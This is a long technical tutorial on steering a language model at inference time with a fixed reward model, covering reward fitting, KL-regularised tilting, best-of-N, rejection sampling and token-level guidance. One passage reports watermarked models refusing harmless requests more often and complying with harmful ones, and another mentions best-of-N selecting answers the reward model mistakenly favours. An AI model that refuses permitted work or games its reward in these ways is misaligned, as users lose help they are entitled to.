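# Steering a language model at inference time with a fixed reward model, and what happens when users disagree

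## How a reward model can steer a language model without retraining

A trained language model can give different, and often better, answers without any change to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The usual tool is a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. While the language model runs, a program uses that number to choose among complete answers or to shift the probability of each next word. This is called inference-time or test-time alignment, where inference means running a trained model. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) contrasts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, which uses the reward model's scores to update the language model's weights.

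The language model being steered is called the base model. Its developers have usually trained it on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned it on instructions, so it already writes fluently and answers questions.

### From token probabilities to answer probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y, with tokens y1 to yn, is the product of the steps:

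p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × … × p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

If the successive tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces that answer 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so any exact wording is extremely unlikely, and it helps to group all the wordings that give the same advice.

Suppose a user asks, "Should my 84-year-old father stop driving?", and the base model can give only four answers. The scores in the last column come from a reward model.

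| Answer | Base probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell him to stop | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| B: back his choice to drive | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| C: agree to abide by an independent driving test | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| D: a general answer that takes no side | 0.40 | 1.0 |

Left alone, the base model gives the noncommittal answer D most often, although D has the lowest score of the four.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

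To train a reward model, developers usually show a rater two answers to the same prompt and record which one the rater picks. They could instead ask raters to grade each answer on a scale, but different raters use a scale differently, and the inconsistency harms the reward model's fit. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the usual architecture, in which the reward model is a pretrained language model that takes the prompt x and the answer y as one text. A linear map then turns the model's internal representation at the last token into a single number, r(x, y).

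To get from picks to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that answer y beats answer y′ to be the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In the example, A scores 1.4 higher than D, so it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a comparison against D. C scores only 0.2 higher than B and should win 55 per cent of the time.

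Training uses the same formula to infer scores from recorded comparisons. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the average loss small. If a rater picks A over D, the loss at the present scores is 0.22, and the update widens the gap between the two scores. If a rater picks D, the loss is 1.62, and the update narrows the gap. These updates cancel out when the predicted share of wins equals the observed share, so a gap of 1.4 means that A won about four in five comparisons. The fitted gap is the same whether individual raters waver between A and D, or 80 per cent of them always pick A and the rest always pick D.

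Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change any prediction, so a score of 2.4 means nothing on its own, and scores for this prompt can't be compared with scores for a question about tax. Each additional point of difference between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one winning by e, about 2.72. The model also ranks the answers in a single order. If most raters picked A over B, most picked B over C, and most picked C over A, no set of scores could reproduce all three majorities.

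### The target: high reward, close to the base model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only aim is the highest average score, the best distribution puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. In the example, the steered model would say A every time. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When researchers trained models for reward alone, the collapse produced repetitive, less fluent text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. A real reward model is also an imperfect estimate, which is a second reason not to maximise the score alone.

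The standard remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution q and a base model p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) × log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) )

with the sum over all answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A model that always gave answer A would sit log(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats, from the base model in the example.

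The goal that training and inference-time methods share is then to find the q that maximises

Σ q(y | x) × r(x, y) − beta × KL(q ‖ p)

where beta is a positive number that sets the price of moving one nat. This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Multiply each answer's base probability by exp(r/beta), and let Z(x) be the sum of these products over all answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes them add up to one:

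t(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Solving this for the reward gives r = beta × (log t − log p + log Z). Put that expression into the goal in place of r. The two terms in log p cancel, and what remains is

beta × log Z(x) − beta × KL(q ‖ t)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals t. The best choice of q is therefore t, called the tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution shifted towards high scores.

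At beta = 1, the tilted probabilities in the example are about 0.55 for A, 0.17 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.18 for D. Tilting raises the average score from 1.62 to 1.95. Subtracting the distance from the base model, 0.16 nats, gives a goal value of 1.79, compared with 1.62 for the base model itself. Always answering A gets the top score of 2.40, but subtracting its distance of 1.20 nats leaves 1.20, which is worse than no steering.

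Answer C has the second-highest score, but its probability hardly changes. An answer gains probability only if its factor exp(r/beta) exceeds Z, the average factor under the base model. For C, the factor is 6.05 and Z is 5.99. How much a high score helps an answer depends on the scores of the other answers the base model would have given, and a low starting probability keeps the answer's final probability down.

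### What beta does

Lowering beta makes distance cheap and lets the scores dominate; raising it pulls the result back to the base model.

| Setting | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.62 | 0 |
| beta = 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 0.01 |
| beta = 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.95 | 0.16 |
| beta = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2.19 | 0.50 |
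| beta = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 1.20 |

Under the base model, the odds of answer A against answer D are three to four. Tilting multiplies these odds by exp(1.4/beta). At beta = 1 the multiplier is about 4.06, which raises the odds to roughly three to one, and it equals the Bradley-Terry odds that a rater picks A over D. At beta = 0.5 the multiplier is squared, to about 16.4. An answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero for any beta, because tilting only multiplies the probabilities the base model already gives.

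Beta can also be read as the Lagrange multiplier of a hard limit on the KL divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) sets such a limit and maximizes the average reward within it. Beta is then the rate at which that maximum would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. In the example, a developer who allows 0.16 nats has in effect chosen beta = 1.

Papers differ in whether they multiply or divide the reward by beta. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) multiplies where the formula above divides, so a large beta in that paper means strong steering.

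*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tilting raises the average score by exactly beta times the sum of two KL divergences, from steered to base and from base to steered. In the example these are 0.163 and 0.170, which add up to the gain of 0.33. The paper also expresses the gain in terms of the base model alone, so a developer can estimate the best attainable gain before steering by sampling and scoring the base model's answers.

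### Two ways to approximate the target

The tilted distribution is easy to calculate for four answers but impossible to compute directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens. Every practical method is therefore an approximation. RLHF, for example, adjusts the weights until the model's own distribution comes near the target. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats such training and reward-guided decoding as two approximations to the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues had already drawn the parallel with statistics, where one can either fit a simpler distribution to one that is hard to work with, or draw samples that behave as if they came from the harder distribution.

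Reranking samples several complete answers from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and uses the scores to choose among them. The most common version, best-of-N, samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Token-level guidance instead changes the probabilities of the next token while the answer is still incomplete. Since an ordinary reward model scores finished answers, token-level guidance needs a way to estimate the final reward from a partial answer, such as a value function trained to predict it.

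Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit on both, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it. The comparison measures reward per nat of KL divergence, not whether people would like the answers better, and best-of-N has to generate N answers to every question.

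### When steering is the better choice

The clearest case for steering without retraining is a model whose weights the developer cannot change. Companies sell access to most of the strongest models only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. As Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, these interfaces generally withhold the full token probabilities too. Developers therefore cannot steer the model by editing those probabilities, but they can still draw samples and score them. The paper's method does this for models that act over many steps. It runs several attempts in parallel, uses a learned value function to estimate how well each is going, and at intervals drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. In simulated online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, it beat careful prompting, and with enough computation at run time it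 also beat GRPO training, which requires access to the weights.

Inference-time steering is also useful when the reward keeps changing. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) counts this adaptability among the main attractions of inference-time methods. If the developer of the driving assistant decides that C deserves a 2.6, the new score applies to the next question, whereas a model trained on the old scores would need retraining.

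The argument for steering when compute is limited needs more qualification. Standard RLHF uses four large models (the one being trained, a frozen reference copy, a reward model and a value model), and Xiao and Zhu describe the process as expensive and unstable. Steering can use just the base model and a reward model. But training happens once, while steering takes extra compute for every question. With eight candidates, for example, the system has to generate and score eight responses. Steering is likely to use less compute overall for a small deployment or a reward that will soon be out of date. Training may be better for a service with heavy traffic and a settled reward.

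### What "fixed reward" means

A fixed reward, like the r(x, y) in the derivation, depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is asking. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that the usual way of fitting such a reward pools all raters' comparisons and models the average probability that someone drawn from the population picks y over y′. That is like assuming one user whose preferences match the average. The alternative is to make the user an extra input to the reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives each type of person a separate reward function, r_i(x, y).

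The reward is "fixed" in the sense that it scores answers the same way for every user. Two people who type the same words get the same four scores and, at the same beta, the same target distribution. Drawing more samples or guiding tokens more accurately brings the output closer to that target of 0.55, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.18 for both of them, whatever each would have preferred. Users can still affect the result by changing the prompt. If someone adds "he has failed two eye tests", the scores may well differ. A developer can also replace the reward model, and the reward is still fixed in this sense as long as the new one also treats all users alike.

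## Reranking: sampling several answers and returning the highest-scored

Reranking is the simpler of the two routes to the tilted distribution, because it needs only finished answers and a score for each.

### The procedure and its cost

Best-of-N has three steps.

1. Sample N complete answers to the prompt x from the base model, independently of one another.
2. Run the reward model on each answer to get N scores.
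3. Return the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and discard the others.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reranking as a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output. The search takes N generations and N scoring calls per question, and generation uses most of the compute. The base model makes one pass per token, so 16 answers of 500 tokens take 8,000 passes, while the reward model scores each finished answer in a single pass. The samples are independent, so they can run in parallel. With enough hardware, the user waits only for the longest answer and the scoring, but sees no text until both are finished.

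Reranking is older than neural language models. In the early 2000s, researchers in machine translation and in parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) had one program list its most probable outputs and a second, slower model rescore them. The second model learned from reference translations or hand-parsed sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) instead used a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries, and tested how optimizing for different scorers with best-of-N affected summary quality. As N increased, summaries chosen by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, stopped improving sooner and at a lower quality than those chosen by the reward models.

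*WebGPT* (2021) applied the method to a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a web browser. Human raters preferred the highest-scored of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68 per cent of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model 58 per cent of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking did little better than reranking alone.

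### Best-of-4 in the driving example

The four answers, from lowest score to highest, are D, B, C and A. Best-of-4 returns D only if all four samples are D, which has probability 0.4^4 = 0.03. It returns B if every sample is D or B and at least one is B, which has probability 0.6^4 − 0.4^4 = 0.10. By the same reasoning, the probability is 0.7^4 − 0.6^4 = 0.11 for C, which leaves 0.76 for A. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that one sample scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

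| N | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 2.21 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 3.17 |

This calculation uses only the order of the scores. If C's score rose from 1.8 to 2.3, C would still rank second, and best-of-4 would return it as often as before. In the tilted distribution at beta = 0.5, however, C's probability would rise from 0.08 to 0.18.

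Even so, best-of-N loses very little reward. At a beta of about 0.45, the tilted distribution lies 0.58 nats from the base model and averages a reward of 2.22, compared with 2.21 for best-of-4. Similarly, in a three-answer example from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-N produced clearly different probabilities from the tilted distribution but a nearly identical trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

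They also prove that best-of-N beats a single base-model answer at most N/(N+1) of the time, as judged by the reward model. If we draw N+1 samples and set one aside as the base model's answer, each is equally likely to score highest when there are no ties, so the one set aside wins with probability 1/(N+1). This limit is 80 per cent at N = 4, 94 per cent at N = 16 and 98 per cent at N = 64. In the driving example, best-of-4 reaches 77 per cent because it often gives the same answer as the base model, and a tie counts as half a win.

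### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Many papers used the formula in the last column of the table as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

The formula is exact in an idealised case where every answer is vanishingly rare and no two have the same score. Give each sample a rank u, the share of the base model's output that scores lower. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N ranks has density N × u^(N−1), and the KL divergence is the average of log(N × u^(N−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the result is

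log N + (N−1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N−1)/N

In the driving example, each answer covers a range of ranks, and A covers 0.7 to 1. Best-of-4 favours the top of that range over the bottom, but the user gets A either way, so this preference doesn't change the output. Merging outcomes in this way can reduce a KL divergence but never increase it, which is why the true figure at N = 4 is 0.58 nats, a little below the 0.64 from the formula.

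The gap grows with N because the formula grows without limit, while the example can't move further than 1.20 nats, the distance for a model that always says A. The formula is accurate when N squared times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than one, so the same answer rarely comes up twice. Long answers usually meet that condition because their exact wording rarely repeats. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose when N was only about 20. Published comparisons that relied on the formula have therefore made best-of-N look somewhat less efficient than it is.

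### Soft best-of-N

With best-of-N, a developer can adjust the strength of steering only by changing the number of samples. Soft best-of-N adds a second control. The program still draws and scores N answers, but then picks one at random, giving candidate i the probability

exp(r_i / beta) / Σ_j exp(r_j / beta)

where the sum runs over the N candidates. If the pool holds one A and one D and beta is 1, the program returns A 80 per cent of the time.

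As N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution with the same beta. At beta = 1, the probability of A is 0.30 with one sample, 0.40 with two and 0.48 with four, and it approaches 0.55 as N increases. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the target and the output is at most log(1 + V/N), where V is the variance of exp(r/beta) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. In the driving example, V is 0.34 at beta = 1, so the divergence with four samples is at most about 0.08 nats. At beta = 0.5, the bound for four samples is 0.23 nats. A low beta needs more samples because the target then puts nearly all its probability on the top answer, which the program can return only if it is among the samples.

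*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with N fixed, lowering beta towards zero turns soft best-of-N into ordinary best-of-N, and raising it without limit brings back the base model. The paper also finds that softening helps most when the reward model is poor, because one overestimated score no longer determines which answer is returned. The benefit can be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested both versions with 75 candidates on models that control robots. Under one type of error, the models completed 45.8 per cent of episodes safely with soft selection and 44.5 per cent with hard selection. No single setting was best across all error types and measures.

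### Rejection sampling

Some papers, including *WebGPT*, call best-of-N "rejection sampling". More often, that term means drawing answers one at a time until one passes a test.

The simplest test is a minimum score. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure rewind-and-repeat. With a threshold of 1.7, the driving assistant rejects B and D and accepts A and C, which make up 40 per cent of samples, so it needs 2.5 draws on average. The output keeps the base model's three-to-one odds between A and C, so their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The average score is 2.25, slightly higher than best-of-4 with its four draws, but the distance from the base model is log 2.5, or 0.92 nats, compared with 0.58 for best-of-4. This fits the general finding of Beirami and colleagues that a threshold gives more reward for a given amount of compute, while best-of-N gives more for a given KL divergence. The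 threshold version also has no limit on the number of draws, so a question on which few answers pass can take a very long time.

A randomised test can produce answers that follow the tilted distribution exactly. It accepts each sample y with probability exp((r(x, y) − M)/beta), where M is a number that no score exceeds. In the example, with M = 2.4 and beta = 1, it takes 1.8 draws on average to get an accepted answer. With real reward models, it takes many more. If M is 5 points above every score the base model usually gets, and beta is 0.5, the test accepts roughly one sample in 22,000. Soft best-of-N avoids this by fixing the number of samples in advance, but it only approximates the tilted distribution.

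### Letting a small model write the candidates

Speculative methods cut the cost of generation by having a small, fast model write the candidates. The difficulty is that reranking the small model's answers would approximate a tilted version of the small model. Geuter and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each score. In the notation used here, the corrected score is

r(x, y) + beta × log(p_large(y | x) / p_small(y | x))

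Soft best-of-N on the corrected scores approaches the large model's tilted distribution as the number of drafts grows. The large model can compute the probability of an existing draft in one pass, which is far faster than generating the text. The number of drafts needed depends on how well the small model covers the outputs the large model would produce.

One method builds a solution one reasoning step at a time, choosing among a small model's drafts by a reward score corrected with the large model's probabilities. If the chosen draft's corrected score falls below a threshold, the method discards all the drafts and has the large model write new candidates for that step. On mathematics and science questions, with small models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and large models of 7 and 14 billion, this cut total running time by up to 28 per cent and was more accurate than soft best-of-N on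 the small model alone. Reward-guided speculative decoding, an older method, applies the threshold without the correction and guarantees only that the average reward is no worse than the small model's. Most models behind a commercial interface don't provide the probabilities the correction requires, so it can't be used with them.

### When reranking pays

Suppose a sample is acceptable with probability p and the scorer always ranks acceptable answers above unacceptable ones. Reranking eight samples then returns an acceptable answer with probability 1 − (1−p)^8. At p = 0.5, this raises the success rate from 50 per cent to over 99. At p = 0.95, reranking can add at most five percentage points, and at p = 0.01 it succeeds only 8 per cent of the time. Reranking should therefore help most when the first answer is often bad but at least one of the others is usually good.

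Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, found roughly this pattern. They compared the first sample with the highest-scored of 8 candidates (12 for robot plans) on four benchmarks, using several openly available models on each. Their scorer removes candidates that fail hard checks, then ranks the rest. On 50 questions about supplied documents, scored on whether answers were both correct and supported by the text, gpt-oss-20B improved from 0.58 to 0.79, while Qwen3-32B, whose first answers were already good, went from 0.80 to 0.83. Phi-4 fell from 0.74 to 0.71, a difference of about one question. On 25 programming tasks that tested for both correctness and security, Qwen3-Coder rose from 0.63 to 0.75 and Qwen2.5-Coder only from 0.76 to 0.78. With samples this small, the differences of two or three points could be chance. The largest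 gains in code came on 150 competition problems, where the share of hidden tests passed rose by 18 points for one model and 21 for the other.

Watermarking can make the first sample worse. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets software recognise machine-written text. One common scheme uses a secret key to pick a random subset of the vocabulary at each step and raises the probability of those tokens, whatever they mean. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested this scheme and another on several instruction-tuned models. Truthfulness fell across the models. Some also complied with harmful requests more often, while Phi-3-Mini refused many more harmless ones.

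Verma and colleagues then sampled two or four watermarked answers and returned the one that a separate reward model scored highest. With four, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unwatermarked level on all four main models, and both unsafe answers and needless refusals fell. Detection of the watermark hardly changed. Picking the most fluent answer (the one with the lowest perplexity) did not repair the damage, so the gain came from the reward model and not simply from having a choice. They predict that if scores follow a bell curve, the average reward grows with the square root of log N, where N is the number of answers sampled, so the first few extra samples give most of the gain.

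Both results depend on a scorer that can tell better answers from worse ones to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a developer can easily overestimate this ability by looking at the scorer's correlation across a whole dataset. The experiment used 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each, all with reference scores, and GPT-5 marked the answers from 0 to 100. The marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset, but choosing answers by their marks achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Most of the correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two answers got the same mark about two-thirds of the time.

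### Choices for the implementer

Temperature controls how varied the candidates are. The sampling program divides the base model's raw token scores by it, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens and values above 1 spread probability more evenly. If the temperature is too low, the pool fills with near-copies. In the robot tests by Ramesh and Huang, Gemma 4 produced identical plans for 13 of the 15 scenes, and every selection method did equally well. The second watermarking scheme that Verma and colleagues studied fixes the output for a given prompt and key, so they had to restore randomness before reranking could work. If the temperature is too high, every candidate gets worse. *WebGPT* used 0.8, chosen after trying different values with human raters. Changing the temperature also changes the distribution the samples come from, and therefore the tilted distribution and the KL divergence.

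A few samples are a sensible starting point, because the win-rate ceiling and the expected reward flatten quickly as N grows, while the compute needed keeps rising in proportion to N. *WebGPT* compared using a fixed amount of compute on more samples or on a larger model, and the efficient combinations were 4 samples for its 760-million-parameter model, 16 for 13 billion and 64 for 175 billion. A large N can also make answers worse by selecting ones that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a way to estimate that risk from the scores alone. If the developer can train the base model and knows that it will run with best-of-N, the training can take this into account. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) transforms the reward for this purpose and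 reports win rates 3 to 8 per cent higher than those of standard training methods when the models run with the procedure they were trained for.

The scorer should be tested on its actual task, choosing among answers to one prompt. Landesberg recommends measuring how often the scorer finds the best candidate, how often it ties, and how much of the possible improvement it captures. Direct comparison can help a judge that gives many ties. GPT-5 captured 61 per cent of the possible improvement when it saw two answers side by side, and 21 per cent when it marked the same answers separately. However, some of those pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, and the advantage did not always hold in stricter tests with four candidates. Comparing every pair also takes 6 calls for 4 candidates and 120 for 16. A scorer can also be learned from experts' worked solutions instead of human comparisons. Fanconi,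 Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) did this in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and reranking 16 samples with their scorer raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

A strict requirement that a program can test reliably should be a pass-or-fail check before scoring. Ramesh and Huang used checks such as whether code runs and whether a cited document exists. They credit most of their gains to these checks combined with a choice among candidates. Adjusting the weights of the softer scores for each task added nothing measurable, because the candidates that passed the checks scored so similarly that new weights rarely changed the winner. On the competition problems, choosing the candidate that passed the largest share of available tests worked better for both models than using the full blend of scores.

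A hard check changes the result most when it removes an answer that the reward model scores highly. If the driving assistant must reject answers that take no side, the best-of-4 result changes only in the 3 per cent of cases where all four samples are D. If a check rejects A instead, the most common result becomes B, at 42 per cent, because 66 per cent of pools contain no C. The program also needs a rule for when no candidate passes. It can sample again, hand the question to a person, or tell the base model which checks failed and ask for a revision. When Ramesh and Huang tried one round of revision with Qwen3-Coder on the secure-programming tasks, the combined score rose from 0.75 to 0.85, and the share of tasks left without an answer fell from 16 to 4 per cent.

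## Token-level guidance: changing the odds of each next token

Reranking generates several answers and keeps one. Token-level guidance adjusts the base model's next-token probabilities, and with exactly the right adjustments it could draw an answer from the tilted distribution in a single attempt. A short formula gives those adjustments, but nobody can compute it for a real model. The methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

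### The exact rule

Write s for the text so far (the prompt and the tokens already chosen) and a for a possible next token. Under the tilted distribution, the probability of a is the total probability of all answers that begin with s and then a, divided by the total for all answers that begin with s. Each answer carries the factor exp(r/beta)/Z. The constant Z cancels, and so does the base probability of having reached s, which leaves

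t(a | s) = p(a | s) × E[exp(r/beta) | s, a] / E[exp(r/beta) | s]

Here E[… | s] is the average over the answers the base model would write if it carried on from s unaided. The value of s puts this average back on the scale of the reward:

V(s) = beta × log E[exp(r/beta) | s]

In terms of values, the rule is

t(a | s) = p(a | s) × exp((V(s, a) − V(s)) / beta)

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so the program only has to multiply each next-token probability by exp(V(s, a)/beta) and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The value of a finished answer is its reward. When we multiply the steps of a whole answer together, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the formula for the tilted distribution. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Q♯* and credit the result to earlier work. The result depends on adding a given token to a text always producing the same new text.

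Suppose two tokens have base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Every answer that continues with the first earns a reward of 1, and every answer that continues with the second earns 2, so the tokens' values are 1 and 2. At beta = 1, the products are 0.7 × e = 1.90 and 0.3 × e² = 2.22, which rescale to probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54. At beta = 0.5, the products are 0.7 × e² = 5.17 and 0.3 × e⁴ = 16.38, which rescale to 0.24 and 0.76.

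A token's value usually depends on beta. The values above stayed the same when beta changed only because each token led to only one possible reward. In the driving example, suppose answers A and D both start with "At" ("At 84, he should stop", "At 84, some people drive well and others don't"), while B and C start with "He". The base probabilities of the first word are then again 0.7 for "At" and 0.3 for "He". Answers starting with "At" score 1.60 on average and those starting with "He" score 1.67, but at beta = 1 the values of the two words are 1.84 and 1.67. "At" has the higher value because it can lead to A, the best answer, and later steps can favour A over D. The rule raises the probability of "At" from 0.70 to 0.73 and then picks A over D 75 per cent of the time, which gives A its target probability of 0.55.

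The value always lies between the average reward and the highest reward the base model could still reach. It is close to the average when beta is large and close to the maximum when beta is small. In between, it can be approximated by adding the variance of the reward, divided by 2 × beta, to the average. A program that uses only the average therefore undervalues openings that could end with a very high or very low reward.

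### Scoring the unfinished text

The easiest substitute for the value is an ordinary reward model's score for the text so far. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the base model's ten most likely next tokens and uses the reward model to score the text with each one appended. It multiplies each score by a weight w, which corresponds to 1/beta, and adds the token's log-probability. It then picks the token with the highest total or samples one, with higher totals more likely. Considering forty tokens instead of ten made little difference.

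On dialogue prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model guided this way earned an average reward 19.56 per cent higher than the same model without guidance. This is weak evidence, because the same reward model steered and scored the answers, and because a percentage change in a Bradley-Terry score depends on the score's arbitrary zero point. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated the guided answer as better or equal in 64 per cent of cases. When Khanov and colleagues set the weight too high, the answers became less relevant to the prompt, and eventually even the reward fell.

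Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, identify the underlying problem, which is that the training loss of an ordinary reward model depends only on the scores of complete answers, so nothing in the training fixes the scores of unfinished ones. A reward model could fit the comparisons perfectly and still give every unfinished answer a score of zero. Guidance would then have no effect until the last token, and in the driving example, "At" would stay at 0.70. A real network does give unfinished answers varying scores, but it has learned from finished answers and may give a half-written sentence a lower score because it is incomplete.

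Their remedy is to train on prefixes too. They cut both answers in a comparison to the same length and label the opening of the winning answer as the winner. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores then predicts how often an answer with one opening beats an answer with the other. This win rate is not the same as the value. In the driving example, an answer starting with "At" beats one starting with "He" 48 per cent of the time, because the weak D cancels out the strong A. Guidance by these scores would therefore lower the probability of "At" to 0.69, whereas the exact rule raises it to 0.73. Rashid and colleagues also prove that the resulting token probabilities come from a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one for each prefix length, so multiplying them does not give the tilted distribution over whole answers.

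Training on prefixes still helped. A separate reward model gave summaries written by GPT-2 Large an average score of 2.36 with prefix training, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.2 for best-of-10. In English-to-German translation, the prefix-trained version scored above the unguided model and ARGS scored below it, though the differences were smaller than the margins of error. Best-of-10 remained clearly ahead on dialogue and general instructions, and GPT-4 chose its answers in a little over half of the comparisons on each task.

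### Learning the value of a prefix

A separate model can also learn to predict, from an unfinished text, the reward the finished answer will receive. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this model a prefix scorer in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. One way to train it is to have the base model write complete answers, score them, and train the prefix scorer to predict the final reward from every position. The other way is to train each prediction to match the scorer's own average prediction one token later, using the true reward only at the end.

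Both versions learn the plain average of the reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that multiplying by exp(average/beta) is optimal when the program steers only one token and the base model finishes the answer. In practice the program also steers the later tokens, which the average doesn't take into account. At beta = 1, guidance by exact averages would give "At" a probability of 0.69. As beta approaches zero, it would always choose "He" and could never reach A. Zhou and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which one branch always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. With strong steering, guidance by averages always takes the first branch, while the exact rule always gets the reward of 1.

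They avoid the error by training the guide to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, from which the value can be calculated for any beta. If answers are either right or wrong, the distribution is given by the probability q that the base model will finish correctly, and the value is beta × log(1 − q + q × exp(1/beta)). To collect training data, they start each answer with the current guided model, switch to the base model at a random point and record the final reward. This trains the guide on the kind of openings it will be given in use.

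| Task and base model | Measure | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems, Llama 3 8B | Correct (%) | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| | KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct (%) | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| | KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Using the exact formula added only about one percentage point of accuracy but cut the distance from the base model by more than half. The guide had 1 billion parameters. A guide of the same size also raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the competition problems from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent.

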